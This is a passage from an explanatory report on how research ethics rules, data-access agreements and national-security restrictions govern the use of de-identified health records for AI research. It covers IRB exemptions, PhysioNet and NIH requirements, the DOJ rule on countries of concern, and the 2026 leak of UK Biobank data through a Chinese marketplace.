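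The project may have had a problem before anyone saw the name, because the rule's definition of identifiable information also covers information with which a person's identity is "associated". A full name in a note seems to meet that definition even if no one has read it. No team can read hundreds of thousands of summaries to check, so the determination depends on trusting the scrubbing program, and the Weill Cornell test of such programs suggests some caution about that.

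A corrected copy also does not change a model already trained on the old one. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, raises a similar problem about patients who withdraw after training. Huang advises teams to distinguish deleting the notes from retraining the model, and to promise retraining only if they can do it. Huang reviews AI studies for Emory University's IRB, but was not stating its policy.

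### SACHRP's argument that the rules no longer fit

SACHRP's 2022 recommendations contain the fullest official argument that these exemptions suit AI badly. Its steps are spread over several answers to the department's questions, but they can be put in order:

1. AI needs very large amounts of data, and often gets them from records that somebody collected for another purpose.
2. Patients have to let a hospital record their information in order to receive care, so they have no real choice about the collection.
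3. Exemption 4 covers much of the later research, which means nobody has to ask the patients or tell them about it.
4. The exemption's protection rests on the idea that the data will not be connected with the patients as individuals. That was a fair assumption when researchers analysed each dataset in isolation.
5. Researchers can now combine datasets, and AI can infer things about people that they never disclosed. Data that nobody can readily identify today may expose someone later.

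The committee concludes that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. It also asks whether a detailed enough set of inferences amounts to a "virtual subject". Researchers could study such a subject without following the rule, even though the work would hardly differ from research on identifiable records.

There are two complaints here, and they need different remedies. One is that patients may be exposed, which depends on the fifth step. The re-identification studies support that step for people who have unusual histories or whose acquaintances know something about them, and much less for everyone else. The other complaint is that patients don't know about the research. A better definition of "identifiable" would not fix that, because patients would still not know even if re-identification were impossible.

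Abolishing the exemption might add a review without leaving most patients any better informed. SACHRP expected that AI research on existing records, if it did come under IRB review, would probably count as minimal risk, go through the expedited process and very likely get a waiver of consent. Perhaps for this reason, the committee did not ask IRBs to start reviewing everything. It called the present approach "not necessarily wrong" and directed its recommendations to the health secretary, asking for a new look at identifiability, including whether the concept is still useful, and a clearer definition of private information. It also wanted ways for the groups that AI research affects to have their interests considered, including when HHS decides what to fund.

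The Common Rule already required agencies to re-examine identifiability every four years, starting within a year of the 2018 revision. The first re-examination appears not to have happened, and SACHRP called it "overdue" in October 2022. An April 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing on this question described the requirement but mentioned no result, which is odd because the agencies should have completed at least two rounds by then. The definition in the government's online text was also unchanged in June, though this isn't conclusive because the agencies could change their interpretation through guidance instead.

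### Why many people prefer the exemptions

The agencies that wrote the HIPAA provision argued that HIPAA already protected patients adequately in this kind of research, and that applying both sets of rules was "unduly burdensome and confusing". Their argument is strongest for the projects SACHRP had in mind, where review would probably end in approval and a waiver anyway.

During the same revision, agencies proposed to bring research on unidentified blood and tissue samples under the Common Rule and to require consent for it. They dropped the plan, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Meeder and Doerr attribute this to opposition from researchers, partly because the requirement would have made existing sample collections unusable. They also recall that officials repeatedly assured a public meeting in 2015 that the proposal did not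 extend to data, so it would not have covered de-identified hospital records.

Requiring consent can also distort the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Northgate patients return to hospital within a month, a rate of 10%. If 50% of those patients agree to research but 80% of the others do, the team gets records for 50 patients who returned and 720 who did not. The apparent rate is 50 ÷ 770, or about 6.5%, and a model trained on these records would underestimate the risk by about a third. In practice, the bias could be small or in the opposite direction, but a team often cannot measure it without some information about the people who refused.

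Other defenders point to the remaining safeguards. In 2004 SACHRP told HHS that there had been few, if any, reported abuses under the Common Rule's older standard of identifiability. That was before most of the techniques that worried the same committee in 2022, and it again counts only reported cases. HIPAA and data contracts restrict researchers, but neither replaces everything an IRB does. In its advice on the HIPAA part of the exemption, SACHRP pointed out that no IRB would check whether a team had used the exemption correctly, and that the Common Rule's duty to report unexpected problems to an IRB would not apply. A contract can forbid re-identification, but patients don't learn from it that their records are in use.

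US rules also do not require that research without consent benefit the public. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* reports that federal advisory bodies recommended such a requirement, but that regulators never added it to the Common Rule or HIPAA. An IRB weighs the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but only if the study is submitted to it for review.

Meeder and Doerr agree with SACHRP that identifiability is failing as a standard, but they consider individual consent unworkable for every large project. They would instead have researchers consult the communities most affected. Some people with rare diseases, they note, would accept more risk to their privacy in return for more research. This is a useful reminder that stricter rules don't always serve patients. However, the proposal leaves open who would speak for the patients of a general hospital,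 who may have nothing in common except where they live.

### How IRBs classify AI projects in practice

There seems to be no published count of how many AI projects IRBs treat as exempt, as outside the Common Rule or as needing review. The evidence is mostly testimony and examples. Report on Research Compliance (2024), a trade publication, quoted a specialist named Comeau as saying that most AI research is "treated like standard research" and may count as minimal risk or even exempt. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* tells surgeons that early work on de-identified data generally qualifies for exempt or expedited review, but does not mention that it may fall outside the Common Rule.

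A single paper can rest on several different IRB determinations. *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States* drew on electronic records from six institutions. The IRBs at Mass General Brigham, the University of Iowa, the Medical College of Wisconsin and Washington University in St. Louis decided that the project was not human subjects research, while the University of Southern California and the University of Florida worked under IRB protocols. This doesn't prove that the committees disagreed, because the sites may have had different tasks. The algorithms began at Southern California, and Washington University reported only summary statistics.

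Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, describe a framework that increases oversight as a system moves from existing records towards real patients. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and that reviewers feel more confident. They criticise an earlier pilot in the Veterans Affairs health system for measuring reviewers' attitudes without showing that its extra questions changed any decisions or protected anyone better. Their evidence for their own framework is adoption and feedback, which leaves much the same gap.

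Other countries have different rules. In the United Kingdom, a research ethics committee need not review a project that uses only information from normal care if the research team cannot identify the patients. A team in England or Wales that wants identifiable records without consent can apply for special legal approval, and an independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on the application. In Denmark, studies that use only the national registers generally need no ethics committee approval unless they involve biological samples or certain sensitive data, such as genome sequences. The Danish rule depends more on the kind of material than on whether the researcher can identify anyone.

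### Why the decision seldom reaches the finished model

To decide whether a project needs review, an IRB office asks what information the investigators will obtain and whether they can identify the people it describes. If the answers put the project outside the Common Rule, the office may close the file before the team has trained a model, and no one has to come back later to ask about publishing the checkpoint.

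Some IRBs have started to ask about AI use. On Emory's form for AI studies, as Huang describes it, teams state whether they will keep the model's weights and whether anything they share outside the team could reveal information about participants. Huang suggests calling in an AI expert when a team plans to distribute a model that was trained on identifiable information and may disclose something about participants. Retrospective analysis of de-identified data with a fixed model usually needs no expert. In a sample answer for a model trained on identifiable notes, the team promises not to distribute the model and to have any reuse checked for memorisation. The University of Michigan asks researchers to address AI considerations even in applications for exempt and secondary-use studies. These are sensible additions, but they don't cover projects whose teams don't have to fill in a form.

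In a full review, under 46.111(a)(2), an IRB should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. For example, it probably should not consider that an insurer might one day use Northgate's readmission model to raise some patients' premiums. SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the provision as also excluding harm to groups, such as a model that reinforces an existing bias. It thought this was lopsided, because IRBs may still count the benefits to society.

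Margaret Levi, a Stanford social scientist, went further in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, saying that IRBs are "legally prohibited" from considering downstream consequences. The provision is narrower than that, covering only the effects of applying *knowledge*. If a checkpoint reveals a training patient's diagnosis, that is a breach of confidentiality, which the rule elsewhere tells IRBs to guard against. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* also urges IRBs to reduce research risks to people who are not legally subjects. An IRB that reviews a project can therefore ask what its checkpoint might reveal. But most projects that train models on de-identified records have no IRB reviewing them, and any limits on release come mainly from the terms on which the team received the data.

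## Who may receive restricted health data

A team that wants restricted health data may have to meet requirements for the person who will use the data, the institution that employs that person, and the country where the institution is located. A researcher can meet two of these requirements and still be refused. A doctoral student in Shanghai with the right training may be refused because of the country where the university is located, and a retired statistician in Ohio may be refused for having no employer to sign the forms. PhysioNet's agreement for MIMIC-IV sets requirements only for the person. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, applies all three kinds of requirements to the controlled-access repositories it oversees.

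### What a PhysioNet user promises

Each member of the university team applies to PhysioNet separately, and nobody signs on behalf of the university. The applicant signs the data use agreement, submits proof of training in research ethics and HIPAA, and states the general purpose of the work. The applicant also names someone who can vouch for them, usually a supervisor if the applicant is a student.

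The agreement, which PhysioNet publishes in full, prohibits users from trying to identify any individual or institution in the data, even with good intentions. A researcher who looks for their own mother's record to test the de-identification has broken it. Users may not share access, so colleagues each need their own approval. A user who finds something that might identify a patient must promptly email PhysioNet its location. The student who found a full name in a discharge summary would have had to email PhysioNet as well as tell the IRB office if they had been working with PhysioNet data.

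The agreement allows the data to be used only for scientific research but does not define the term, so a company that wants to train a commercial product on MIMIC-IV has to judge for itself whether that counts. Anyone who openly publishes results must also put the code in a repository that other researchers can use. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue afterwards. The licence that PhysioNet attaches to MIMIC-IV has nearly the same terms and also requires users to keep their training up to date.

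The agreement requires little detail about the project and no analysis plan. It sets no end date and names no penalty, and its security standard is "reasonable and prudent care". These light requirements make MIMIC-IV practical for students and people without a large institution's support, but they also make PhysioNet rely heavily on its users' honesty.

### Sending records to an online language model

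The ban on sharing access became harder to apply once researchers started using commercial chatbots to summarise or label clinical notes. A researcher who pastes a discharge summary into an online service has sent it to the company that runs the service. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) confirms that the agreement prohibits this sharing, including through an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

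The same notice sets conditions for using cloud services and APIs. The service must not retain the data, train models on them or let its staff read them. The notice warns that many services keep data by default, and that even those advertising "zero data retention" may log or cache what they receive. A researcher who cannot fully verify how a service handles data should not use it. Presumably a company that retains nothing does not count as having been given access, although the notice does not state this explicitly.

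PhysioNet does not check or endorse any service, so researchers are responsible for ensuring that the one they use meets the requirements. This is difficult because they can read a company's terms but cannot inspect its servers. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a language model on the team's own computers instead. This avoids the problem, but is less helpful to a team that chose an online service because it lacked suitable hardware.

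### How an institution applies to NIH

NIH requires an institution to support each request. Under NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), the requester must be a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher who supervises the people using the data. Doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and lab technicians cannot apply. If a doctoral student on the university team wants to try the readmission method on a heart study in an NIH repository, the student's supervisor must apply from a university email address. Repositories must reject requests from addresses such as Gmail.

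The supervisor submits a statement of the research objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits any limits on the data's use. A signing official, usually from the university's research office, then certifies the request. The official must have the authority to bind the university legally and cannot be the researcher making the request. Because both sign the agreement, the university cannot later treat a breach as the supervisor's responsibility alone.

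An NIH Data Access Committee approves or rejects the request. If the supervisor has a collaborator at another university, the collaborator must submit a separate request with exactly the same title and research description, unless both researchers and both signing officials sign a single request. Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the team must report its progress, publications and any violations, even if nothing has changed.

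According to WashU, for new and renewed requests the university must also use a computing environment that complies with NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The government designed them for sensitive but unclassified information held outside its own systems. They are much stricter than "reasonable and prudent care", and a university without a compliant environment has to build one or pay to use someone else's.

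After a data leak, the university or the supervisor must notify NIH within 24 hours of discovering it and send a detailed written report within three business days. NIH can end the project, suspend access to all its controlled-access datasets for the researcher or the whole institution, and seek a court order. Many of the datasets also come with a Certificate of Confidentiality, a federal protection that binds everyone who receives the data. With few exceptions, recipients may not disclose identifiable, sensitive information about a participant without that person's consent, even in a court case.

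At the end of the project, the supervisor and the signing official must ensure that all copies and versions of the dataset are destroyed, including those on outside computing services. NIH receives a signed assurance, but not proof, that the copies are gone. The supervisor and official may keep only what law, regulation or government policy requires, and cannot use it to answer new questions without another approval. A supervisor who moves to a new university must close the project first, then apply again from there.

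These terms concern datasets, and a trained model is not obviously a "version" of one. NIH has addressed generative models trained on its controlled genomic data in a separate 2025 notice. Its rules for developers, who build and maintain repository software, are broader. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires developers to destroy "data derivatives" as well as copies, and gives imputed datasets (in which software has filled in missing genetic data) as one example. Developers get access for two years at a time but cannot use it for research, including research on methods. A developer who wants to train a new model on the data has to submit a research request.

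### The September 2025 standards

Much of this process became uniform only recently. In a notice of 24 September 2025, NIH (2025) said the number of its controlled-access repositories had grown substantially over the previous decade, and that it wanted consistent rules for privacy, national security and public transparency. The standard procedures for requests took effect on 1 November 2025, and rules on security, data submission and transparency followed on 25 February 2026.

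Under the NIH guidebook, repositories that missed a deadline had to shut off access until they complied, move the data to a compliant repository, or persuade NIH that particular datasets no longer needed controls. NIH will not currently consider the last option for genomic data. The rules can therefore interrupt researchers' work even when the researchers have done nothing wrong.

Repositories must also verify each applicant's identity. NIH wants them to adopt a central login service with formal identity checks, but accepts simpler checks in the meantime, such as confirming that the researcher and the signing official use the same institution's email domain. Staff may also look for the applicant's published papers. This can help confirm that the person is real, but it works less well for new researchers and those who rarely publish in journals.

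Each repository must log who downloaded what, when and from which country, and must publicly post users' names, institutions and research summaries. Participants can then find out who is using a study's data, which most hospital patients in de-identified datasets cannot do.

The standards apply only where federal employees review the requests, or where a partner system uses federal employees for that purpose. If Northgate's own staff decide on requests to its repository, the standards do not apply, even if the repository has an NIH grant. The guidebook prohibits existing NIH repositories from removing federal employees from the process to avoid the standards.

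### The draft policy on which data need controls

The September standards govern how repositories release controlled data. In December 2025 NIH proposed a second policy, on which data researchers must control in the first place. The draft would cover all NIH-supported research that generates human data or derives data from human data, cell lines or tissue samples. Its list of protected types is:

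- covered personal identifiers, meaning listed details such as names, birth dates or account numbers in certain combinations
- precise geolocation data, accurate to within 1,000 metres
- biometric identifiers
- genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data, which describe a person's genes, the chemical marks on them, and the proteins and RNA made from them
- personal health data
- personal financial data
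- individual-level clinical trial data
- images of the face or head, including brain scans

Most of the list comes from a Justice Department rule on national security. NIH added the clinical trial data and the head images. "Personal health data" is by far the broadest entry, covering diagnoses, test results, height, weight, vital signs and exercise logs. The draft has no exception for de-identified data and no minimum number of participants. The half-hour heartbeat recordings that MIT began mailing out in 1980 would probably need controls if a team produced them with NIH money under this policy. Data already shared would need a risk assessment but could stay open.

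Researchers could still share protected data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. The consent exception is of little use for secondary research on hospital records, because nobody asked the patients about research.

The draft would also apply to repositories not covered by the September standards. To hold protected data, they would have to review requests in advance, verify identities, restrict sharing with certain countries and use a security standard such as NIST SP 800-171. User registration with non-binding guidance would not be enough. PhysioNet's user agreement is binding but contains no country restriction and names no security standard, so a repository relying on the same terms would probably have to add both before accepting new NIH-funded patient data.

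NIH received 142 comments by the 18 March 2026 deadline. Two researchers replied on the first day, and both objected to the security standard. Lucina Uddin of UCLA wrote in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* that scientists in "lower-resourced settings" cannot readily meet the standard and that it effectively prevents data sharing. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at UC San Diego who leads large NIH-funded studies, supported NIH's aim of protecting participants but called the standard disproportionate. She pointed out that the government wrote it for information with possible national security importance, whereas most NIH controlled-access data are de-identified.

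FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, also agreed with the goal but warned of unintended consequences. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington policy institute, supported NIH's efforts to tighten access, arguing that China had relied on federally funded genomic repositories to advance economic and "dual-use" (civilian and military) ambitions.

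NIH does not appear to have issued a final version. A list of policy changes at Harvard Medical School, with entries up to mid-November 2026, describes the proposals as still under consideration.

### Countries of concern

Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions located in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela from NIH controlled-access repositories and the associated data. The restriction depends on the institution's location, and the notice does not mention nationality. As worded, it still allows a Chinese citizen employed by a university in Boston to work with the data but excludes an American employed by a university in Beijing.

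The list of countries comes from the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule known as 28 CFR part 202. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and restricts transactions that could give these countries, or "covered persons" linked to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. A covered person can be a university in one of the countries or a researcher who lives there. The department is concerned that a hostile government could use the data for blackmail, espionage or tracking critics, and that AI makes large datasets easier to exploit.

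De-identified data that falls outside HIPAA and the Common Rule can still be subject to the national security rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk U.S. sensitive personal data* (2025) defines the term to include data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". Coverage depends on the number of Americans in the dataset. WashU (2025) gives the threshold as 10,000 people for personal health data and 100 for genomic data. MIMIC-IV is about 36 times the health threshold.

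The difference is partly explained by who might receive the data. A HIPAA expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, and that recipient is usually a research team with no wish to try. An intelligence service might hold stolen insurance files or travel records to match against the data, and would not care about breaking a contract. FDD's objection doesn't depend on re-identification, because a country that wants to develop drugs or train medical models can benefit from the data without knowing who anyone is.

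The rule regulates transactions, though, and still allows some transfers. It prohibits "data brokerage", meaning the sale of data, the licensing of access to data, or similar commercial transactions with a recipient who did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. If the parties meet set security requirements, it allows jobs, service contracts and investments that would expose bulk health data, but it is stricter about genomic and related data. Several of its worked examples involve researchers.

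| Situation | Result under part 202 |
|---|---|
| A US researcher and a co-author in a country of concern exchange bulk genomic data for a paper, and no money changes hands | Not data brokerage |
| A university in a country of concern gives a US researcher a grant to study bulk health and genomic data, and requires a copy | Data brokerage, so prohibited |
| A US organisation sells annual memberships that include access to its bulk data, and a covered person joins | Data brokerage, so prohibited |
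| A US genetic testing company employs IT staff who live in a country of concern and can see its bulk genomic data | Prohibited |
| A US hospital hires a covered researcher for genomic research that a federal grant pays for | Exempt, but prohibited without the federal funding |

The first example suggests that a free research licence such as PhysioNet's is not data brokerage either, although the words "licensing of access to data" could be read to cover it. The example also shows that one rule can allow an exchange that another prohibits. If the co-authors' data came from an NIH controlled-access repository, NIH would prohibit the transfer even though no one had paid for it.

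Under the last example, from CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, a federally funded team can make a transfer that a charity-funded team cannot, even with the same data and foreign partner. The University of Rochester tells its staff that the exemption is narrow because the federal grant must direct or authorise the transfer. It also warns that bringing a covered person to the United States to receive the data could count as evasion. The University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions* adds that NIH's bar is a separate policy, so an exemption from the Justice Department rule does not give access to NIH's repositories.

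According to the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC)'s *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program*, civil penalties for violations can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. These penalties give universities good reason to apply the rule more broadly than its text requires. UIC tells staff that there is no educational exemption and that students and researchers living in the six countries could not access the data.

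The Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that UCLA announced a review process for such sharing on 23 October 2026, more than 18 months after the restrictions began. The university's email described the federal rules as prohibiting researchers from sharing sensitive personal information with people or organisations "associated with" the six countries. This description is broader than the Justice Department's example of the unpaid co-authors. More than a dozen other universities have adopted restrictions, including Cornell and the University of Florida. A researcher's options may depend more on how a university's compliance office interprets the rule than on the rule itself.

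### National registers that foreign researchers cannot request alone

Some countries restrict their national health data to their own institutions. In Denmark, the national statistics office, Statistics Denmark, authorises Danish research institutions to use the country's registers, and researchers must work under their institution's authorisation. A foreign researcher can take part by affiliating with one of these institutions, which is then responsible for how they use the data. The records stay on Statistics Denmark's own computers.

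South Korea's National Health Insurance Service insures nearly the whole population and offers researchers a sample cohort of about a million people. Researchers abroad have generally gained access through joint studies with Korean investigators. Taiwan's insurance database has been stricter, and published studies have long carried a notice that only Taiwanese citizens may apply. In both cases, an outsider's realistic route is to find a local partner who applies for the data, runs the analysis and passes on the results. The outsider may help design the study and write the code.

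These datasets cover most of a country's residents, few of whom gave specific consent to research, so governments understandably want someone they can hold accountable if something goes wrong. A Danish authority can suspend a Danish university's access far more easily than it can enforce a contract in Texas. Outside researchers therefore depend on a local partner who has time, shares their interest in the question and is willing to risk losing access. This is a particular problem for researchers who want to challenge the partner's published work.

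### What eligibility rules achieve, and whom they exclude

The best argument for vetting institutions is that they have more to lose than individuals do. If one laboratory's carelessness leads NIH to suspend a university's access to all NIH controlled-access datasets, every researcher there who uses them is harmed, so the university has a strong reason to train its staff, secure its computers and check who is on each project. An institution can also still be held responsible after a student has graduated and stopped answering emails. PhysioNet can remove a user, but its agreement gives the user's employer no formal role.

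This argument works well for careless handling and leaks, but less well for private searches. A professor is not obviously less tempted than a doctoral student to look up a former partner, and a download log is no better than AI-READI's watermark at detecting such a search. Institutional approval does not prevent every leak either. UK Biobank also approves researchers through their institutions, and its data still appeared in online sale listings in 2026.

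NIH's rules exclude independent researchers. A freelance statistician, a retired professor or a small patient group has no permanent post at the required level and no signing official. Any of them might be competent and careful, and some might be more willing than a university department to question an established result. PhysioNet's agreement does not exclude them. PhysioNet accepts somewhat weaker accountability in return for a much wider group of users, which seems reasonable for data with shuffled dates and no names, but less so for whole genomes.

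The standard allows poorer institutions to receive the data, but complying with it is expensive. A large university can spread the expense of 110 security controls over hundreds of projects, while a small college might need them for only one. The college could rent a compliant computing environment, but it would still have to pay the rent and find someone to manage it. It is unclear how many projects the standard has prevented. Uddin and Tapert, who both work at large universities, describe the burden from experience but do not measure it. An institution that looked at the requirements and never applied would leave no record of having been excluded.

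Tapert's objection also depends on whether de-identified research data have much national security value, a question that better security rules cannot settle. The Justice Department believes large health datasets are strategically valuable even without names, which would make the standard a natural choice. If the data have little such value, the government is making universities protect them with a standard meant for something else.

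The public evidence for the Department of Justice's view is stronger for other kinds of data than for research datasets. The rule's introduction describes incidents involving phone locations near military bases, a fitness app that exposed the movements of presidents' bodyguards, and black-market sales of Chinese citizens' records, but none involving a research dataset. The department also used classified sources, but maintains that the unclassified evidence is sufficient by itself. Without a past incident, caution is much easier to defend for genomes, which last a lifetime and reveal things about relatives, than for a few thousand blood pressure readings.

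A sensible system would set stricter eligibility rules for more revealing data. PhysioNet roughly does this, leaving most of its collection open and checking users only for datasets such as MIMIC-IV. The draft NIH policy would move away from this approach. Unless an exception applied, exercise logs from 40 volunteers would need advance review, identity checks, country restrictions and the same security standard as 100,000 genomes. A large university could meet these requirements, but a small college might reasonably decide not to run the study.

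## National data kept in secure research environments

Once Northgate's repository has sent its records to a university, it has to trust the university to use them properly and delete them afterwards. The alternative is a secure research environment, which keeps the records where they are. Approved users log in to the data holder's computer system, analyse the records there, and take away only results that someone has checked. British researchers often call this a trusted research environment, and NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, calls its own a Secure Data Environment.

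Denmark already keeps its national register data in secure research environments. In Britain, people recently took volunteers' data out of UK Biobank's platform and advertised it for sale. NHS England also recently halted an AI project called Foresight over what researchers were doing with the data inside its system.

### From approval to export

Suppose Northgate builds such an environment and the university team applies to train its readmission model there. Northgate reviews the project and decides which records the team needs. Each team member then takes a training course and receives a personal account. The researchers log in from their own offices, but the records and programs stay on Northgate's machines, and Northgate blocks the researchers from copying files out. When the team wants to take out a result, such as a table of readmission rates, it asks Northgate to release the file.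 A checker examines the file and exports it if it reveals nothing about any individual patient.

UK LLC, which links data from long-running British health studies, follows these steps. Its users get only the minimum data their project needs, and two trained statisticians check every set of results before export.

Many British data holders organise their safeguards under the "Five Safes" framework. The UK's Office for National Statistics published it in 2003 with four parts, and it later grew to five, according to a report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026). The committee also described how UK Biobank applied each part.

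| Part | Question for the data holder | UK Biobank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | It approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these users behave responsibly? | It vets all researchers |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal? | It supplies only de-identified data |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent misuse? | Its contract has strict security requirements |
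| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anyone? | It reviews researchers' publications |

The last two answers are weak because a contract is only a promise about the setting, and a review of publications comes after the results have left. The Five Safes set no minimum standard, so a data holder can answer all five questions even if nobody checks exports. Before the sale listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking", and that no independent body had assessed it against the Five Safes.

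Research outputs can identify a patient even when they contain no names. UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and to round the others to a base of at least five. Suppose one table shows that 12 patients had a rare disease and 7 of them returned to hospital. A later table covers only those under 90 and shows 11 patients, of whom 6 returned. Neither table contains a group smaller than five, but subtracting one from the other shows that the only patient aged 90 or over went back to hospital. If the team rounds to the nearest five, both tables show 10 patients and 5 returns, and the difference disappears. A checker who saw only the second table would have no reason to object, so checkers also need a record of what they have already released.

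### How UK Biobank moved from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions and gave samples. Unlike the patients in MIMIC-IV, they consented to let academic and commercial researchers around the world use their data and linked health records.

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, which required them to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years.

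UK Biobank seems to have moved to a platform at least as much because of the size of its data as because of concern about security. It decided to sequence every participant's whole genome, which would produce petabytes of data, far more than most universities could store. It opened its Research Analysis Platform to all researchers in September 2021 and never offered the whole genome sequences for download. Researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data.

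By then UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. In April 2026 about 1,200 of them were still running and entitled to keep their copies. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data from finished projects. About 200 institutions held exemptions, which UK Biobank created after some imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. The platform could not control any of these copies.

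### Copies on public code sites

Journals often want researchers to publish their code so that others can verify the results. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder to a site such as GitHub can easily include a file of participants' data by mistake. UK Biobank reports that this became a growing problem during 2025, and that it suspended a major US university because one researcher there had been careless. Deleting the file may not be enough, since someone could have already copied it.

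UK Biobank's contract prohibited sharing the data, but no technical barrier prevented a researcher from posting a downloaded copy on a public website. Protection therefore depended on the researcher's own care, which failed. Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run an audit program before posting code on GitHub. UK Biobank also searches the main code sites every day. A fast scan searches every version of each file for patterns such as participant numbers, and then an AI system assesses whether the suspicious projects contain real data. If they do, the researcher removes them or UK Biobank sends a legal takedown notice.

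Lord Tarassenko, a UK Biobank volunteer who once led a study using its data, told the House of Lords on 28 April that researchers may change jobs and leave data on their personal GitHub pages, where their old university would not know to look (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that this would become impossible because researchers could no longer download data, but that depends on the platform blocking downloads, which it had just failed to do.

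### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or freely available summary statistics, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

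The first listing advertised coded health records and other data on all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank staff approached the seller as a potential buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead investigator said that an unregistered postgraduate researcher had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and offered them for sale.

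The third listing gave so little detail that UK Biobank had a contractor obtain a sample, which led it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The project's lead investigator gave a similar explanation, saying that a temporary employee, also not registered, had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

The second listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements, and participant numbers in its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead investigator in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset and said it was not theirs. UK Biobank found that the dataset had gone to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, but nobody has explained how the Beijing project's participant numbers got into the advertisement. UK Biobank banned both hospitals named in the original trace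 and may reconsider when the investigation ends.

The accounts of borrowed logins come from the institutions, and the Oversight Committee acknowledges that UK Biobank could not independently verify them. A hospital has an interest in blaming an unregistered junior. The committee also knew nothing about the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. However, UK Biobank's contractor had obtained real participant data connected with the third listing, so at least one seller could supply it. Anyone else who got a copy could repeat the Guardian's re-identification test on a person they knew. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing from the study.

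### Which safeguards failed

Project approval did not obviously fail in the first and third cases. The hospitals had approved projects, and UK Biobank had vetted the researchers registered on them, but vetting could not cover a colleague who used someone else's account.

If what the hospitals say is right, the login was the first safeguard to fail. Personal accounts are supposed to let the data holder know who is using the data. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. This works well against stolen passwords, but less well when the account's owner is willing to help someone else log in.

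The next failure came during analysis. UK Biobank had marked its own files as non-downloadable, but researchers could download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take their results away. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved modified the participant data and then exported it. The rules prohibited passing off participant data as results, but no software enforced this.

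No person or program inspected the contents of outgoing files, so anyone who got a file past the block could take it out. The company running the platform watched for unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. UK Biobank's separate internet monitoring did not flag the listings either. An outside risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have known.

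### The suspension and the planned export check

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, at the government's request, and emailed 28,582 researchers. The shutdown stopped analyses that were still running. Users complained about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones, although most accepted the reason for the closure. UK Biobank initially told them to expect access again in early May.

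UK Biobank had been planning an output check before the listings appeared. NHS England had made this check a condition for adding coded records from GPs (family doctors), a plan the government approved in February 2026, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). Under the new system, every file leaving the platform must pass through an "airlock", and an AI program then judges whether the file contains results or participants' records. People would decide the difficult cases.

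UK Biobank gives conflicting dates for this system. Its website says the end of 2026, while the Oversight Committee's summary says early 2027. The detailed timetable in the committee's report has the airlock ready in October or November 2026, but the AI program not until April to June 2027. Planning around April to June 2027 seems safer, since the airlock would need a large staff without the AI program.

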